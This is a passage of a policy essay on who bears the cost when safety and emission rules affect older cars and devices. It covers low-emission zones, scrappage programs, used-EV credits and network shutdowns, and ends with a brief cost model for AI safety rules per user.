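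Another approach uses cameras and steering data to look for unusual eye movements, facial features or weaving. Someone with a tremor, a drooping eyelid or an eye-movement disorder could look impaired on every trip. Some older people and people with lung disease can't blow hard enough for the breath-based ignition interlocks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers. A passive breath sensor wouldn't need a hard blow, but enough of the driver's breath would still have to reach it. NHTSA has built a device that imitates a drunk person's breath for testing, but a fair test would also need real drivers from each of these groups, with a separate error rate for each.

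Alcohol sensors can also break as cars age. If a broken sensor keeps the car from starting, a later owner can't put off the repair as they could with automatic braking. If the car still starts, it has lost the protection, and drunk drivers have a reason to break the sensor. NHTSA will have to choose between these outcomes if it writes the rule.

### When the network or the software ends

Some safety features stop working even though no part has broken. In a car with automatic crash notification, the airbag sensors detect a crash and a built-in modem calls an emergency centre, which sends help to the car's location. The modem works only on the kinds of mobile network it was built for. When the phone company turns those networks off, the car can no longer make the call, although its airbags still inflate.

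In the United States, AT&T closed its 3G network in February 2022, T-Mobile in the summer and Verizon at the end of the year. Some carmakers kept crash notification working with a software update or a new modem. Others ended it in models that relied on 3G, as Toyota did in many cars from the 2010s.

The shutdown also affected medical alarms, which let older or disabled people call for help by pressing a button. Alarm companies had to replace the 3G units in people's homes, and they asked the Federal Communications Commission to make AT&T delay the shutdown because the pandemic had slowed the work. AT&T closed the network on schedule. Anyone who still had an old unit and had missed the letters might find out that it no longer worked only after a fall. The phone companies gained because they could reuse the radio frequencies for faster services, but alarm companies and their customers paid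 much of the cost.

Those American crash-notification services were voluntary, and many required a subscription. In the EU, a similar system called eCall has been compulsory in new types of car since 2018, and the early versions rely on 2G and 3G. The EU is now requiring new cars to use 4G or 5G for these calls, but this doesn't upgrade cars already on the road. As European phone companies close their older networks, owners of cars with the early versions will lose a feature that the law required them to buy.

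Automatic braking software runs inside the car, so it doesn't need a phone network. It may still need updates to fix faults or security holes, and no carmaker will provide them forever. Other products depend on the maker's servers and can stop working when the company turns those servers off.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Products expected to be used for longer should get longer support. Makers must also tell buyers when support will end. The Act doesn't oblige phone companies to keep old networks running, and it exempts cars and medical devices covered by other EU safety laws.

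Five years of support would be far too short for a car. If each owner keeps the car for five years, the second and third owners would have no support. With a medical alarm, the person left without support is more likely to be the original user, who will be five years older and probably more dependent on the alarm.

Longer support costs money as well. If updates cost a maker $5 per car each year, extending support from five years to 15 would add $50 to the cost of a new car, ignoring interest. Used-car buyers would share that cost only if they knew how much support was left and cared about it.

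## Restricting or banning old vehicles

A standard for new cars affects owners of old cars slowly, and at first it tends to raise the value of their cars (the Gruenspecht effect). A restriction on using old cars, by contrast, makes them less useful the day it starts, and it can lower their price as soon as buyers hear about it. Owners have to accept a lower resale price, pay a charge, buy another car or give up some trips.

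Suppose an old diesel and a similar petrol car each sell for €4,000, and a city then bans the diesel. If the diesel falls to €3,400 and the petrol car rises to €4,200, the diesel's owner can switch to the petrol car for €800. Owners who would lose less than that by staying out of the city will keep the diesel, so nobody able to switch should lose more than €800. But if the only permitted cars on sale are newer and cost €8,000, the owner needs another €4,600 to switch. A household that can't raise the money may lose far more than €800, for example by giving up a job in the city.

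There is little direct evidence on resale losses. *The Impact of Low Emission Zones on Vehicles Fleet* (Garson, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies. Börjesson and colleagues (2021) used expected changes in resale prices to estimate drivers' losses from a hypothetical ban in central Stockholm, stricter than most real ones, and found that the costs far exceeded the benefits. In Santiago, Fardella and colleagues (2023) concluded that restricted cars became cheaper and moved to nearby areas. Part of the owners' loss was therefore a gain for buyers in those areas, who paid less for cars but were exposed to more of the pollution.

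### How France classifies its cars

In a low-emission zone, a city bans or charges older, more polluting vehicles. French zones ban them, using a windscreen sticker called Crit'Air that shows a car's class. The shares below come from *Les voitures en circulation en France au 1er janvier 2025* (2025), published by SDES, the statistics office of the French environment ministry.

| Class | Cars in it, by date of first registration | Share of French cars |
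|---|---|---|
| E | Electric and hydrogen | 2.9% |
| 1 | Petrol from 2011, plug-in hybrids, gas | 35.7% |
| 2 | Petrol 2006–2010, diesel from 2011 | 35.0% |
| 3 | Petrol 1997–2005, diesel 2006–2010 | 17.9% |
| 4 | Diesel 2001–2005 | 5.2% |
| 5 and unclassified | Diesel 1997–2000, all petrol and diesel cars before 1997 | 3.4% |

The classes are a crude guide to pollution. In Garson and colleagues' emission figures for 2019, a typical petrol car from the early 2000s emitted 116 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and a diesel from around 2012 emitted 593, while their fine-particle emissions were about the same. The petrol car is in class 3 and the diesel is in class 2, so a ban on class 3 excludes the older, cheaper petrol car but still allows the more polluting diesel.

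A 2021 law required every French urban area with more than 150,000 people to create a low-emission zone. The government relaxed the timetable in 2023, after which only Paris and Lyon had to ban Crit'Air 3 cars from January 2025. Just over a quarter of household cars in those two areas were rated Crit'Air 3 or worse, according to SDES's *Which households own Crit'Air 3 or higher-emission cars*. The share was about four in ten among the poorest fifth of households but only 2–3% in company fleets, so the ban hardly affects people who drive a company car.

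These figures are shares of cars, and many poor households don't own one. Insee (2024) reports that more than a third of all households in Lyon's zone have no car. The ban therefore affects fewer than four in ten poor households, but those affected will probably struggle to afford a replacement.

### What drivers did when the zones came in

Garson and colleagues studied nine zones that began restricting private cars between 2021 and 2023. They did the study for INSEE, the French national statistics institute, which published it in August 2026. They used a national register, built from registration records and roadworthiness inspections, to count the cars of each class in each area every January from 2011 to 2025. They could also see how many cars residents bought, sold and scrapped.

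They compared the nine areas with 26 similar ones that had no restrictions on private cars by 2024. They measured changes from three years before each zone began to two years after, starting early in case drivers reacted to the announcement. They left Paris out of the main comparison because no other French city resembles it closely enough.

| Class | Actual change in number of cars | Estimated change without a zone | Effect of the zone (percentage points) |
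|---|---|---|---|
| E and 1 | +88.4% | +82.6% | +5.8 |
| 2 | −4.3% | +2.8% | −7.1 |
| 3 | −34.5% | −30.0% | −4.5 |
| 4 | −53.6% | −48.1% | −5.5 |
| 5 and unclassified | −64.1% | – | Not significant |

Most of the decline in class 3 and 4 cars would have happened without the zones. Two years after a zone began, nitrogen oxide emissions from residents' cars were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been, and emissions of fine particles and carbon dioxide were about 2% lower. Garson and colleagues calculated these figures from the types of car and the distances driven, and did not measure the air. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because 14 of the comparison areas introduced their own zones in 2025 and drivers there may already have been preparing for them.

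The zones mainly changed which cars people bought. Two years after the zones started, residents were buying 14–24% fewer class 3 and 4 cars from sellers outside their area, and 11–12% more used cars in the cleanest classes. Both shifts began about a year before the zones did. Scrapping rose by 6–8% at first, mostly among the oldest cars, and then returned to normal. Households generally didn't replace their cars sooner than planned or drive significantly less.

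Waiting until the next purchase is the cheapest way to comply, because a household that needs another car anyway pays only the extra cost of a permitted one. But without the zones, the number of class 3 cars would have fallen by only 30% in five years, so five years' notice still leaves most of them on the road. Owners of very old cars change them often, but usually for another old car, so notice helps them only if permitted cars are cheap enough by the time they buy.

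Drivers reacted this strongly even though the police hardly enforced the bans. The fine is €68 for a car and €135 for a heavy goods vehicle, and France issued only about 2,300 such fines in 2024, out of 26.5 million traffic fines. Even if all of them had been for heavy vehicles, they would have totalled little more than €300,000. The study is a poor guide to what strict enforcement would cost households, because strict enforcement might force many more of them to replace a car early.

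Cities postponed or abandoned some bans after buyers had prepared for them. Paris announced in 2019 that it would ban class 2 cars in 2024, then postponed the ban to 2030. Marseille and Rouen abandoned their plans to ban class 3 cars. A household that paid extra for a cleaner car so it could keep driving into the city would have been able to do so without paying extra.

### Evidence on income

In the INSEE study, Garson and colleagues divided municipalities, rather than households, into three groups by average living standard, because the register doesn't record household income. The zones changed the mix of cars more in low- and middle-income municipalities than in rich ones, where cars were already cleaner. In 2019, cars in classes 4 and 5 and unclassified cars made up about 20% of all cars in the poorest group of municipalities and 14% in the richest.

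The timing of sales is better evidence of what people paid than the larger change in the mix of cars, which doesn't measure costs. Residents of middle-income municipalities began selling more of their older cars a year before the zone started, but residents of low-income municipalities did not. Garson and colleagues suggest that people there couldn't afford to replace their cars early. If so, they were also more likely to sell after the ban had lowered the price of older cars, although the study has no price data. Some people in poor municipalities are well off, so this is only weak evidence about poor households.

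*What drives inequalities in Low Emission Zones' impacts on job accessibility?* (Liotta, 2025) estimated how many jobs workers could still reach under the restrictions. Blanc (2026) reports in *Zones à Faibles Émissions* that low-income workers lost more access than better-off workers in six of the eight French zones the study covered. The low-income workers were more likely to own a restricted car and to live where public transport was poor.

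*Le passage au Crit’Air 3 dans les ZFE-m* (Laprie, 2026) estimates that a ban on Crit’Air 3 vehicles in France's main cities would affect 2 million households. About 840,000 of them have no credible public transport alternative, and 136,000 of those, or about 7% of all affected households, are also in a precarious position. A government could help a group that small directly, though a household just outside it may still struggle to buy a car.

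### How many households would have no way to adapt

In *Vulmob, un indicateur de vulnérabilité multidimensionnel*, Blandin, Bouscasse and Mathy (2025) assessed how vulnerable households are around Grenoble, in the French Alps. They counted how many of 13 possible difficulties each household had, including low income, night work, a long commute and poor public transport, and classed those with at least six as highly vulnerable. About 34,700 of the region's 359,427 households were in that group.

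The researchers then used travel surveys to simulate a ban on classes 3 to 5 and unclassified cars at all hours. This is much stricter than the real zone, which in 2024 banned only class 4 and worse. According to Insee, the real ban applied from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays. For each affected car trip, the researchers checked whether the person could walk, cycle or take public transport instead. If not, they checked whether the trip was for something the person could do outside the zone, such as shopping.

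| | Highly vulnerable households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Share the ban affects | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Share of trips the ban affects | 17% | 8.9% |
| Affected households that can't switch to another form of transport | 59% | 43% |
| Affected households that also can't change destination | 45.8% | 28.1% |

The last row represents about 1,530 highly vulnerable households whose only remaining option was to buy a permitted car. The researchers assumed that the 51% with below-median incomes couldn't afford one, which leaves about 780 households with no solution. The study gives their share of the population as 0.08%, but its counts imply 0.2%.

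Even 0.2% underestimates the share of households in difficulty, because the researchers applied the affordability test only to highly vulnerable households. By their figures, about 7,200 other households would also have to buy a car. If half of those had below-median incomes too, around 4,400 households in total, or 1.2% of those in the region, would have no solution.

The estimate also depends on a lot of cycling. Electric bikes alone replace 29% of the affected trips, and the simulation does not account for age or disability. On the other hand, it leaves out car-sharing, and the real zone's shorter hours would spare many night workers. Blandin and colleagues are right that the worst-affected group is small enough for targeted help, but many people might not make the changes that the simulation shows are possible.

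### Life satisfaction in London

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone charges drivers of older vehicles £12.50 a day. A driver who enters five days a week for 46 weeks would pay £2,875 a year, which could exceed the value of the car. The zone began in central London in 2019, expanded in 2021 and has covered all of Greater London since 2023.

Blanc compared the life satisfaction of Londoners with that of people in six other large English cities before and after each expansion. On a scale from 1 to 7, satisfaction fell by about 0.4 points in the 2021 expansion area and 0.2 points in the 2023 area. It fell by about 0.8 points among people with low incomes. The fall was around 0.3 points where public transport was good and more than 0.5 where it was worse. Satisfaction also fell more among workers who owned a car than among those who didn't.

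The pattern is plausible, but the effect is implausibly large. If the charge affected only 40% of residents, each would have to lose a full point to lower the average by 0.4. The true share was probably much smaller, since 94% of vehicles in London already met the standard in 2022, according to DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2025), a regional office of the French environment ministry. Some owners had already paid to replace their cars, but rents and the aftermath of the pandemic may also have affected London differently from the other cities.

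An earlier study of German zones by Sarmiento, Wägner and Zaklan (2023) also found that life satisfaction fell, by 0.13 to 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. As a share of the scale, the effect of London's 2021 expansion is three to five times as large. Blanc attributes most of the difference to the choice of comparison group, which is a reason not to rely on the London figure.

Life satisfaction is also a poor measure of the health benefits, because someone who avoids a heart attack thanks to cleaner air never finds out, while a driver notices a £12.50 charge immediately.

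### Who breathes the cleaner air

The health benefits are substantial. Sarmiento and colleagues found that German zones reduced nitrogen dioxide and coarse particles in the air. Other studies that Blanc reviews found less respiratory and heart disease, and fewer prescriptions for children's breathing problems. Garson and colleagues report that Wolff (2014), covering an earlier period in Germany, estimated the health benefits at about $2 billion and the cost of upgrading vehicles at about $1 billion.

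The people who get these benefits often don't pay for them. A poor family without a car who live beside a busy road in the zone get cleaner air for nothing, and so does a rich neighbour with a new electric car. A cleaner who drives in from a suburb in a 2004 diesel pays but gets little of the benefit at home.

Whether a zone helps poor people overall therefore depends partly on where they live. Blandin and colleagues cite a comparison of Brussels, where poorer residents mostly live near the centre with good public transport, and London, where the reverse is true. A zone could reduce inequality in Brussels but increase it in London. In Grenoble, 84% of the affected households lived inside the simulated zone, so most of those who would pay would also breathe the cleaner air.

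Some of the pollution moves elsewhere. Garson and colleagues found that French zones led to more old cars being sold to other areas, probably less densely populated ones. Moving a car doesn't reduce its emissions, but fewer people breathe them. Rural buyers get a cheaper car, but their neighbours aren't compensated for the extra pollution.

### France's attempt to abolish its zones

French opponents of the zones argued that they were unfair to poor households, which are less able to replace old cars. The evidence partly supports this. Poor households that own cars are much more likely to own a restricted one, and the Grenoble simulation found that the most vulnerable would have the fewest alternatives. But no study here measures how much money poor French households have lost, and with so few fines, many drivers could ignore the bans at little risk. According to Blandin and colleagues, a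 2023 Senate report that warned of a "social and territorial" divide relied on an online consultation. Such a consultation can show that people are angry, but not how many are worse off.

In April 2026 parliament voted to abolish the zones, as part of a law to simplify economic life. Members of the far-right National Rally and the conservative Republicans had added the repeal by amendment. Socialist, Green and some centrist members then referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect.

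France's Constitutional Council struck out the repeal of low-emission zones on 21 May because it had too little to do with the original bill, according to The Connexion's *Constitutional Council blocks removal of low-emission zones for drivers in France*. The council did not rule on whether the zones were fair or effective. Guimbretiere (2026) notes in *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l’exigence de dialogue démocratique*, a statement for the CFDT trade union, that the council removed 25 articles from the law in all.

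The National Rally tried again with a separate bill. LCP's *ZFE* (2026) reported that debate ran out of time at midnight on 8 October without a vote, so the zones remained in law.

The effect on drivers depends on the city. Dijon currently lets every car in, and Reims has postponed its class 3 ban until 2029, according to The Connexion's *France's ZFEs*. In June, Caradisiac's *Cette grande métropole française va interdire les Crit'Air 3 puis 2* (2026) reported that Strasbourg was planning to keep 43,000 cars off its streets in 2027, while Lyon was slowing its restrictions. In Garson and colleagues' calendar, the periods without fines for class 3 cars in Greater Paris and Strasbourg run until the end of 2026. Unless the cities extend them, many owners of these cars will risk a fine for the first time in January 2027.

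## Paying owners to scrap old vehicles

When a city restricts old vehicles, their owners have to pay for replacements themselves. A scrappage program moves some of that cost to taxpayers by paying people to scrap an old vehicle, often on condition that they buy a newer one. More than 15 countries ran such programs during the 2008–2009 recession. The American one was officially the Car Allowance Rebate System, better known as Cash for Clunkers.

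A buyer who traded in an old vehicle in the summer of 2009 got a voucher for $3,500 or $4,500 towards a new one. The larger voucher went to buyers whose new vehicle saved more fuel. The old vehicle had to run, be less than 25 years old and, in most cases, get no more than 18 miles per gallon. Its owner must have kept it registered and insured for the past year. The dealer destroyed the engine by running it on a sodium silicate solution instead of oil.

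*Cash for Clunkers* (Gayer and Parker, 2013) describes how the $1 billion Congress set aside for trade-in vouchers was meant to last until November but ran out by the end of July. Congress added $2 billion, and the program closed on 24 August after 677,842 trades and $2.85 billion in vouchers. The program was meant to help carmakers and save fuel, but one designed to spread automatic braking would involve the same choices about who can take part.

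### Why a voucher for a new car misses many poor owners

The economist Alan Blinder promoted paying owners to scrap old vehicles in 2008, partly to help poor people, who own many of the oldest cars. Congress dropped that aim, setting no income limit and accepting only new vehicles as replacements.

The average vehicle bought under the program cost $22,592 and the average voucher was worth about $4,200, so a typical buyer still had to pay around $18,400. People who drive a $1,500 car usually do so because they can't afford to spend that much, and even with the voucher, a new car cost far more than another old one.

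The voucher was also worth less than its face value, because the owner gave up a working car:

real subsidy = voucher − what the old car would have sold for

An owner who traded in a $1,000 car for a $4,500 voucher gained $3,500, while one whose car was worth $4,500 gained nothing. In the dealership data that Busse and three other economists used, the voucher exceeded the car's value by about $2,400 on average. If that held nationally, around $1.2 billion of the $2.85 billion replaced the value of the cars that dealers destroyed.

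Gayer and Parker used a national spending survey to find program participants, picking out households that had bought a new vehicle in July or August 2009 and reported a trade-in value of exactly $3,500 or $4,500.

| Households in the 2009 survey | Median income before tax |
|---|---|
| Likely participants | $69,921 |
| Other buyers of new vehicles | $75,000 |
| Other buyers of new or used vehicles | $53,000 |
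| All other households | $40,000 |

Only 53 households met the definition. Incomes vary so much that the median of such a small group could easily be $9,000 too high or too low. The $5,000 gap between participants and other new-car buyers could therefore easily be due to chance, although Gayer and Parker report it as statistically significant. The $30,000 gap between participants and households in general is probably real.

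### Existing loans kept some owners out

In *Accelerator or Brake?*, Green, Melzer and colleagues (2016) used the same survey but asked whose behaviour the voucher changed. They compared households that owned an eligible car worth less than $5,000 with households whose similar car used slightly too little fuel to qualify. Between July and September, households replaced about 0.5% of the ineligible cars with new ones, compared with 1.9% of the eligible cars.

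Buyers received the money at the dealership and could use it as a down payment. This mattered because about 80% of new-car buyers borrow, and a $4,500 voucher was larger than the down payment on nearly 70% of purchases. But anyone who still owed money on the old car had to repay that loan first, so an owner who owed $2,000 had $2,500 of the voucher left.

Green and colleagues found that the program had no effect on households with a loan on the old car. Credit-card debt and mortgages made no clear difference, which suggests that the problem was finding cash at short notice, not debt in general. But only about 6% of the eligible cars had a loan, so these loans kept out fewer people than the price of a new car did.

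Green and colleagues also found that owners with after-tax incomes below $24,000 responded almost as strongly as richer owners, which seems to conflict with Gayer and Parker's table. The estimate is imprecise, but both results could be right. Green and colleagues measured extra purchases among people who already had an eligible car. Gayer and Parker's participants also include people who would have bought a new car that summer anyway, and they tend to be better off. The number of trades was less than 2% of the 35 million eligible cars worth under $5,000, so nearly all owners of such cars got nothing, whatever their income.

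### Buyers kept the whole voucher

A dealer can capture part of a subsidy by giving smaller discounts to customers who have one. *Did "Cash for Clunkers" Deliver?* (Busse, Knittel and colleagues, 2012) compares what people with and without vouchers paid for identical vehicles. Buyers kept 101% of the voucher's real value, which is statistically indistinguishable from 100%. When a dealer had just one or two suitable vehicles left, buyers still kept 88%. They kept about 82% of the rebates that carmakers offered.

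Carmakers added their own money. Their average rebate on qualifying vehicles rose from $1,448 in the months before the program to $2,070 during it, then fell to $1,357 after it ended. Rebates on other vehicles barely changed.

The comparison would miss a price rise that dealers charged all buyers, with or without a voucher. It also leaves out some scrap money that dealers kept. The law required them to estimate the old car's scrap value and pass it on to the customer, minus $50 for their trouble. Gayer and Parker report that many dealers put the value at exactly $50 and so paid nothing. After a warning from Oregon's attorney general, many dealers there sent their customers cheques.

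### Sales came sooner, and the cars were cheaper

*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2014) uses records of every household vehicle in Texas to compare households whose oldest car got 18 miles per gallon, which just qualified, with those whose oldest car got 19, which just failed. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so any sudden difference at the cutoff in what they bought is probably due to the program.

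They estimated that 59% of the vouchers went to people who would have bought a new vehicle in the same two months. The rest would have bought one by April 2010. Green and colleagues estimated that the program led to many more extra purchases while it ran, about 506,000, which means only a quarter of participants would have bought then anyway. They also found that the difference had disappeared by the following spring.

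Participants in Texas also spent about $5,000 less on their new vehicle than they otherwise would have, because the fuel rules steered them towards small cars. The most popular choice was the Toyota Corolla. *A stalled stimulus* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, gives a larger drop of about $8,000. Hoekstra and colleagues calculated that the program reduced the industry's revenue by $3–4 billion in under a year, which is more than taxpayers spent on it.

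That national figure may be too high. To get $4,500 towards a passenger car, the owner of an 18-mpg car had to choose one that got at least 28 mpg, while the owner of a 12-mpg car could choose one that got 22 mpg. The households in the Texas comparison therefore had more reason than most to buy a small car. The buyers weren't worse off, since they could have ignored the voucher and bought the bigger car.

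A safety program with the same design would spend more than $4,000 per car to put people into new cars less than a year sooner. Its more lasting effect would be to remove the old cars from the road.

### Did the program make used cars unaffordable?

People still blame Cash for Clunkers for the price of used cars. The House Budget Committee Republican staff's *Budget Boondoggle Award* made an early version of this claim, arguing that the program was pricing poor families out of the market. It said the typical family in the poorest fifth owned a car worth $4,500, and that replacing it with even a used subcompact would cost more than twice as much.

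The worry is reasonable, because destroying cheap cars reduces their supply, but the program was small. Canis (2020), in *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles*, a report for Congress, points out that nearly 700,000 cars is a tiny part of a fleet of more than 250 million. A fairer comparison is with the number of eligible cars worth under $5,000, and it is about 2% of that.

Busse and colleagues looked for an effect in 13 million sales at wholesale auctions. They scored each car by how closely it resembled the ones that people had traded in. If the program had created a shortage, the prices of the most similar cars should have risen relative to the rest. In the month after the program ended, the average price of these cars was $368 lower than in the months before it began, and it showed no sign of rising relative to the prices of other used cars. They suggest that many of the traded-in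 cars wouldn't have been for sale anyway, because their owners would have kept them for some time.

Auction data miss many of the cheapest cars, which pass directly from one private owner to another, so a local shortage of $1,000 cars might not show up at auction. A large national rise in prices very likely would have.

The recession explains the high used-car prices of the following years much better than the program does. According to Canis, Americans bought 16.5 million new cars and light trucks in 2007, 13.5 million in 2008 and 10.6 million in 2009. Compared with sales at the 2007 rate, the two-year drop left almost 9 million fewer vehicles to reach the used market later, about 13 times as many as the program destroyed.

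The program can't be responsible for prices today either. The destroyed vehicles were 16 years old on average. At the scrapping rates that Jacobsen and van Benthem measured for cars of that age, about half would have been scrapped within five years anyway, and fewer than one in ten would still exist in 2026.

Under a permanent program, by contrast, owners could always exchange a qualifying car for a $3,500 voucher, so nobody would sell one for much less, as Busse and colleagues note. Someone who now buys a $1,500 car to get to work would have to pay more than twice as much, and might never be able to use the voucher.

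### California pays more, to fewer people

Hoekstra later suggested that a better program would offer low-income households at least $10,000. The California Air Resources Board runs a program roughly like this, *Clean Cars 4 All*, which pays people to scrap an older, more polluting car and replace it with an electric car or plug-in hybrid. The replacement can be second-hand if it is no more than eight years old. The grant for an electric car is $10,000, or $12,000 in neighbourhoods that the state classes as disadvantaged. People who don't want another car can take $7,500 for public transport or an electric bike instead.

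Letting owners put the grant toward a used car means it covers more of the price, and it could also spread safety features. In 2025 the oldest permitted replacement was a 2018 model. Many 2018 cars have automatic braking, which a car old enough to scrap almost certainly lacks.

To qualify for the program, a household can't earn more than three times the federal poverty level, which was about $96,000 for a family of four in 2025. Many families who aren't poor fall under that limit. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration counted 6,722 buyers in 2025 who qualified for a sales-tax reduction that comes with the program. About 71% of them had incomes up to 225% of the poverty level, or roughly $72,000 for a family of four. The figures don't separate buyers near the top of that range from those close to the poverty line.

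Those buyers' cars cost about $23,000 on average, judging by total sales. Even after a $12,000 grant, a family would still need $11,000. The California Air Resources Board's newer *Driving Clean Assistance Program* offers loans at no more than 8% interest to help with that. It covers areas without a local program and also accepts people who have no car to scrap.

The local programs can be stricter. The Bay Area Air District's *Eligibility* page requires a car from model year 2007 or earlier that still works and is in the applicant's name. A family whose car broke down for good last month can't qualify with it, though they need a replacement more urgently than most. California's legislature evidently suspects that the grants miss some of the people they are for. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 44125.5* shows that the state must identify underserved groups among those eligible,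 with particular attention to people with the lowest incomes and households that mainly speak a language other than English.

For most eligible families, getting a grant depends less on the rules than on whether the money has run out. The California Air Resources Board's *FY 2025-26 Expenditure Record* (2025) allocates $25 million to the local programs, but the board could commit only three-quarters of it until the state's finance department released the rest. At $12,000 each, the full $25 million pays for about 2,100 cars in a state of 39 million people. The statewide program had a further $160 million and had replaced 5,900 vehicles by November 2025, according to the board's *Outcomes and Results for the Driving Clean Assistance Program*.

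### London dropped its income test

London paired its charge on older vehicles with a scrappage scheme. In January 2023, seven months before the charge spread to the whole city, the mayor, Sadiq Khan, opened a £110 million fund. It paid £2,000 for a car that didn't meet the standard, and more for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. Owners could instead take a smaller payment and a bus pass.

At first only Londoners who received certain low-income or disability benefits could apply for the car grant. Eligibility was easy to check, but the rule excluded low-paid workers who didn't claim those benefits. It also excluded people who lived just outside London and drove in to work, although they had to pay the charge too.

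Much of the money was still unspent that summer, and anger about the charge was growing. Khan extended the grants to families who received child benefit. About a week before the charge spread, he extended them to every Londoner with a car that didn't comply, and applications rose sharply. The budget eventually reached £210 million, and the scheme closed in September 2024.

Opening the scheme to everyone helped workers whom the benefits test had missed, but it also meant paying people who could easily have replaced their cars without help. The total number of grants is therefore a poor measure of how much of the money reached poor households. People outside the city were never eligible.

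The £2,000 grant was much smaller than California's, but an owner could comply cheaply by buying a 15-year-old car, because most petrol cars from about 2006 onwards met London's standard. The grant didn't require a replacement, so someone who decided to live without a car could keep the cash.

### Tax credits for used electric cars

Another way to reach poorer buyers is to subsidise used cars without requiring anyone to scrap one. From January 2023 the US government offered a tax credit of 30% of the price of a used electric car or plug-in hybrid, up to $4,000. The car had to cost no more than $25,000 and come from a dealer. Single buyers qualified with incomes up to $75,000, and married couples with incomes up to $150,000.

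Allcott, Kwon and Snyder (2024) show in *Equitable Energy Transitions?* that, in a simple market, subsidising new cars has the same effect as subsidising used ones. Suppose the government pays $4,000 to anyone who buys a used electric car. Buyers compete for a fixed number of cars and bid the price up by $4,000, so the money goes to the first owner. People who buy new cars expect that higher resale price, so they are willing to pay more for a new one. Conversely, a subsidy for new cars puts more electric cars on the road, which later makes used ones cheaper. The two subsidies differ only in the interest on money that arrives a few years later.

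The result depends on several conditions. Every buyer must be eligible, a higher price must not save any cars from the scrapyard, and new-car buyers must think about resale. Allcott and colleagues work out what happens to used prices soon after a surprise credit, when nobody can make more used cars:

price rise per dollar of credit = share of buyers eligible × B ÷ (B + S)

Here B is how strongly buyers respond to price, and S is how strongly scrapping responds to price. Owners rarely scrap nearly new cars, so S is close to zero and the price should rise by the credit times the share of buyers who are eligible. If 60% are eligible, a $4,000 credit raises prices by $2,400. Eligible buyers end up $1,600 better off, and buyers who earn too much to qualify pay $2,400 more.

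Actual prices rose by much less. Allcott and colleagues had records of about 39% of US dealers' used-car sales. They compared the prices of cheap electric cars with those of expensive ones that didn't qualify, then made the same comparison among petrol cars to remove other trends. They found no clear price increase in the first months of 2023 and could rule out a rise of more than $390 on a $20,000 car. Eligible buyers who claimed the full $4,000 therefore kept at least nine-tenths of it.

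This may be partly because many eligible buyers ignored the credit or couldn't use it. In 2023 they had to claim it on their tax return, and people who owed little tax got little or nothing. From January 2024 a dealer could take the credit straight off the price, even for buyers who owed no tax. The number of cars priced at or just under the $25,000 limit, relative to the normal number, then more than doubled, which suggests many more buyers cared about the credit once they could get it immediately.

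Sellers might have captured more of the credit over time. In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, prices of used electric cars rose by about 9% at first and by over 14% later, so richer people who couldn't claim the credit still gained when they sold their cars. But a 9% rise on a $20,000 car is $1,800, more than four times the largest early rise consistent with their own data. Congress ended the credit for cars bought after September 2025, so we can't observe whether its long-run effect would have been closer to the simulation or to the early data.

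### Coupons for a cheap adapter

Sometimes owners can keep an old product by buying an add-on instead of replacing it. When the United States switched off analogue television in 2009, older sets that used an aerial could no longer receive most stations without a converter box, which cost roughly $40 to $70. The government gave any household that asked up to two $40 coupons, so most people could keep a working television for a small payment.

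The coupons had no income test at the start, but few rich people want a converter for an old television, so much of the aid went to people who weren't rich anyway. The money was also easy to find, because the switch to digital television freed radio frequencies that the government auctioned to phone companies for around $19 billion, over ten times the value of the coupons that people used.

The coupon program's problems were more in its administration than in the idea. Coupons expired after 90 days, and at first recipients could not replace expired ones. The program also counted unused coupons against its budget until they expired. In January 2009, weeks before the planned switch, it reached its spending limit and put millions of requests on a waiting list. Congress moved the switch from February to June and added money.

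Households asked for about 64 million coupons and used about 35 million. Some people had probably ordered them just in case, while others missed the deadline or couldn't find a box in time. About 2.5 million households still weren't ready when the analogue signals stopped. Some also needed a new aerial, which the coupon didn't cover.

Safety technology can rarely be added cheaply to old cars. A $50 device can't give a 2008 car reliable automatic braking, because the software has to control the brakes and needs sensors the car doesn't have.

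### What decided who gained

The table shows one household under all five programs. The household has a working car worth $1,500 (or £1,500) and an old television, and it qualifies for every payment. The prices of the used electric car, the London car and the converter are examples.

| Program | Payment | Replacement | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for Clunkers | $4,500 | New car, $22,600 | $18,100 |
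| Used electric car credit | $4,000, plus $1,500 from selling the old car | Used electric car, $20,000 | $14,500 |
| California grant | $12,000 | Electric car, $23,000 | $11,000 |
| London grant | £2,000 | Older petrol car, £3,000 | £1,000 |
| Television coupon | $40 | Converter, $50 | $10 |

The price of the cheapest permitted replacement mattered more than the size of the payment. California offered several times as much as London, yet the London household had far less left to pay. An income test alone would have kept Cash for Clunkers vouchers from richer buyers, but a poor household would still have needed $18,100.

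Income tests matter more when poor people can afford the replacement, because the tests then keep a limited budget from going to people who would have replaced the product anyway. London shows how hard it is to choose a test. Checking whether applicants receive benefits is quick but misses many people on low pay. A high income limit like California's includes them, but they then compete with better-off families for a few thousand grants.

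## How the cost of AI safety rules reaches users

A carmaker has to fit sensors to every car, but a company that runs a chatbot can test the model once and then offer it to 100 million people. The cost of a safety rule per user of an AI product therefore depends heavily on how many users the product has.

Besides testing, a rule's fixed costs include most audits, documentation and work to prevent theft of the model. Per-use costs include the computing a safety filter needs to check each answer, monitoring for misuse, and the wages of people who review an AI system's decisions.

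added cost per user = pass-through × (fixed cost ÷ users + per-use cost × uses)

Suppose a rule costs a company $20 million a year in testing and audits, regardless of how much people use its product, and the company passes the full cost on to its users. With 100 million users, each pays $0.20 a year, but with only 100,000, each pays $200, close to the price of a year's subscription to a leading chatbot.

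Per-use costs don't shrink as a company grows. If an answer costs $0.002 in computing and a filter adds 10%, the filter adds $0.60 a year to the cost of serving someone who asks for 3,000 answers. Human review costs far more. A reviewer on $30 an hour who spends two minutes on a case costs $1. That is a minor expense for a loan application, but reviewing every chatbot answer would cost 500 times as much as producing it.

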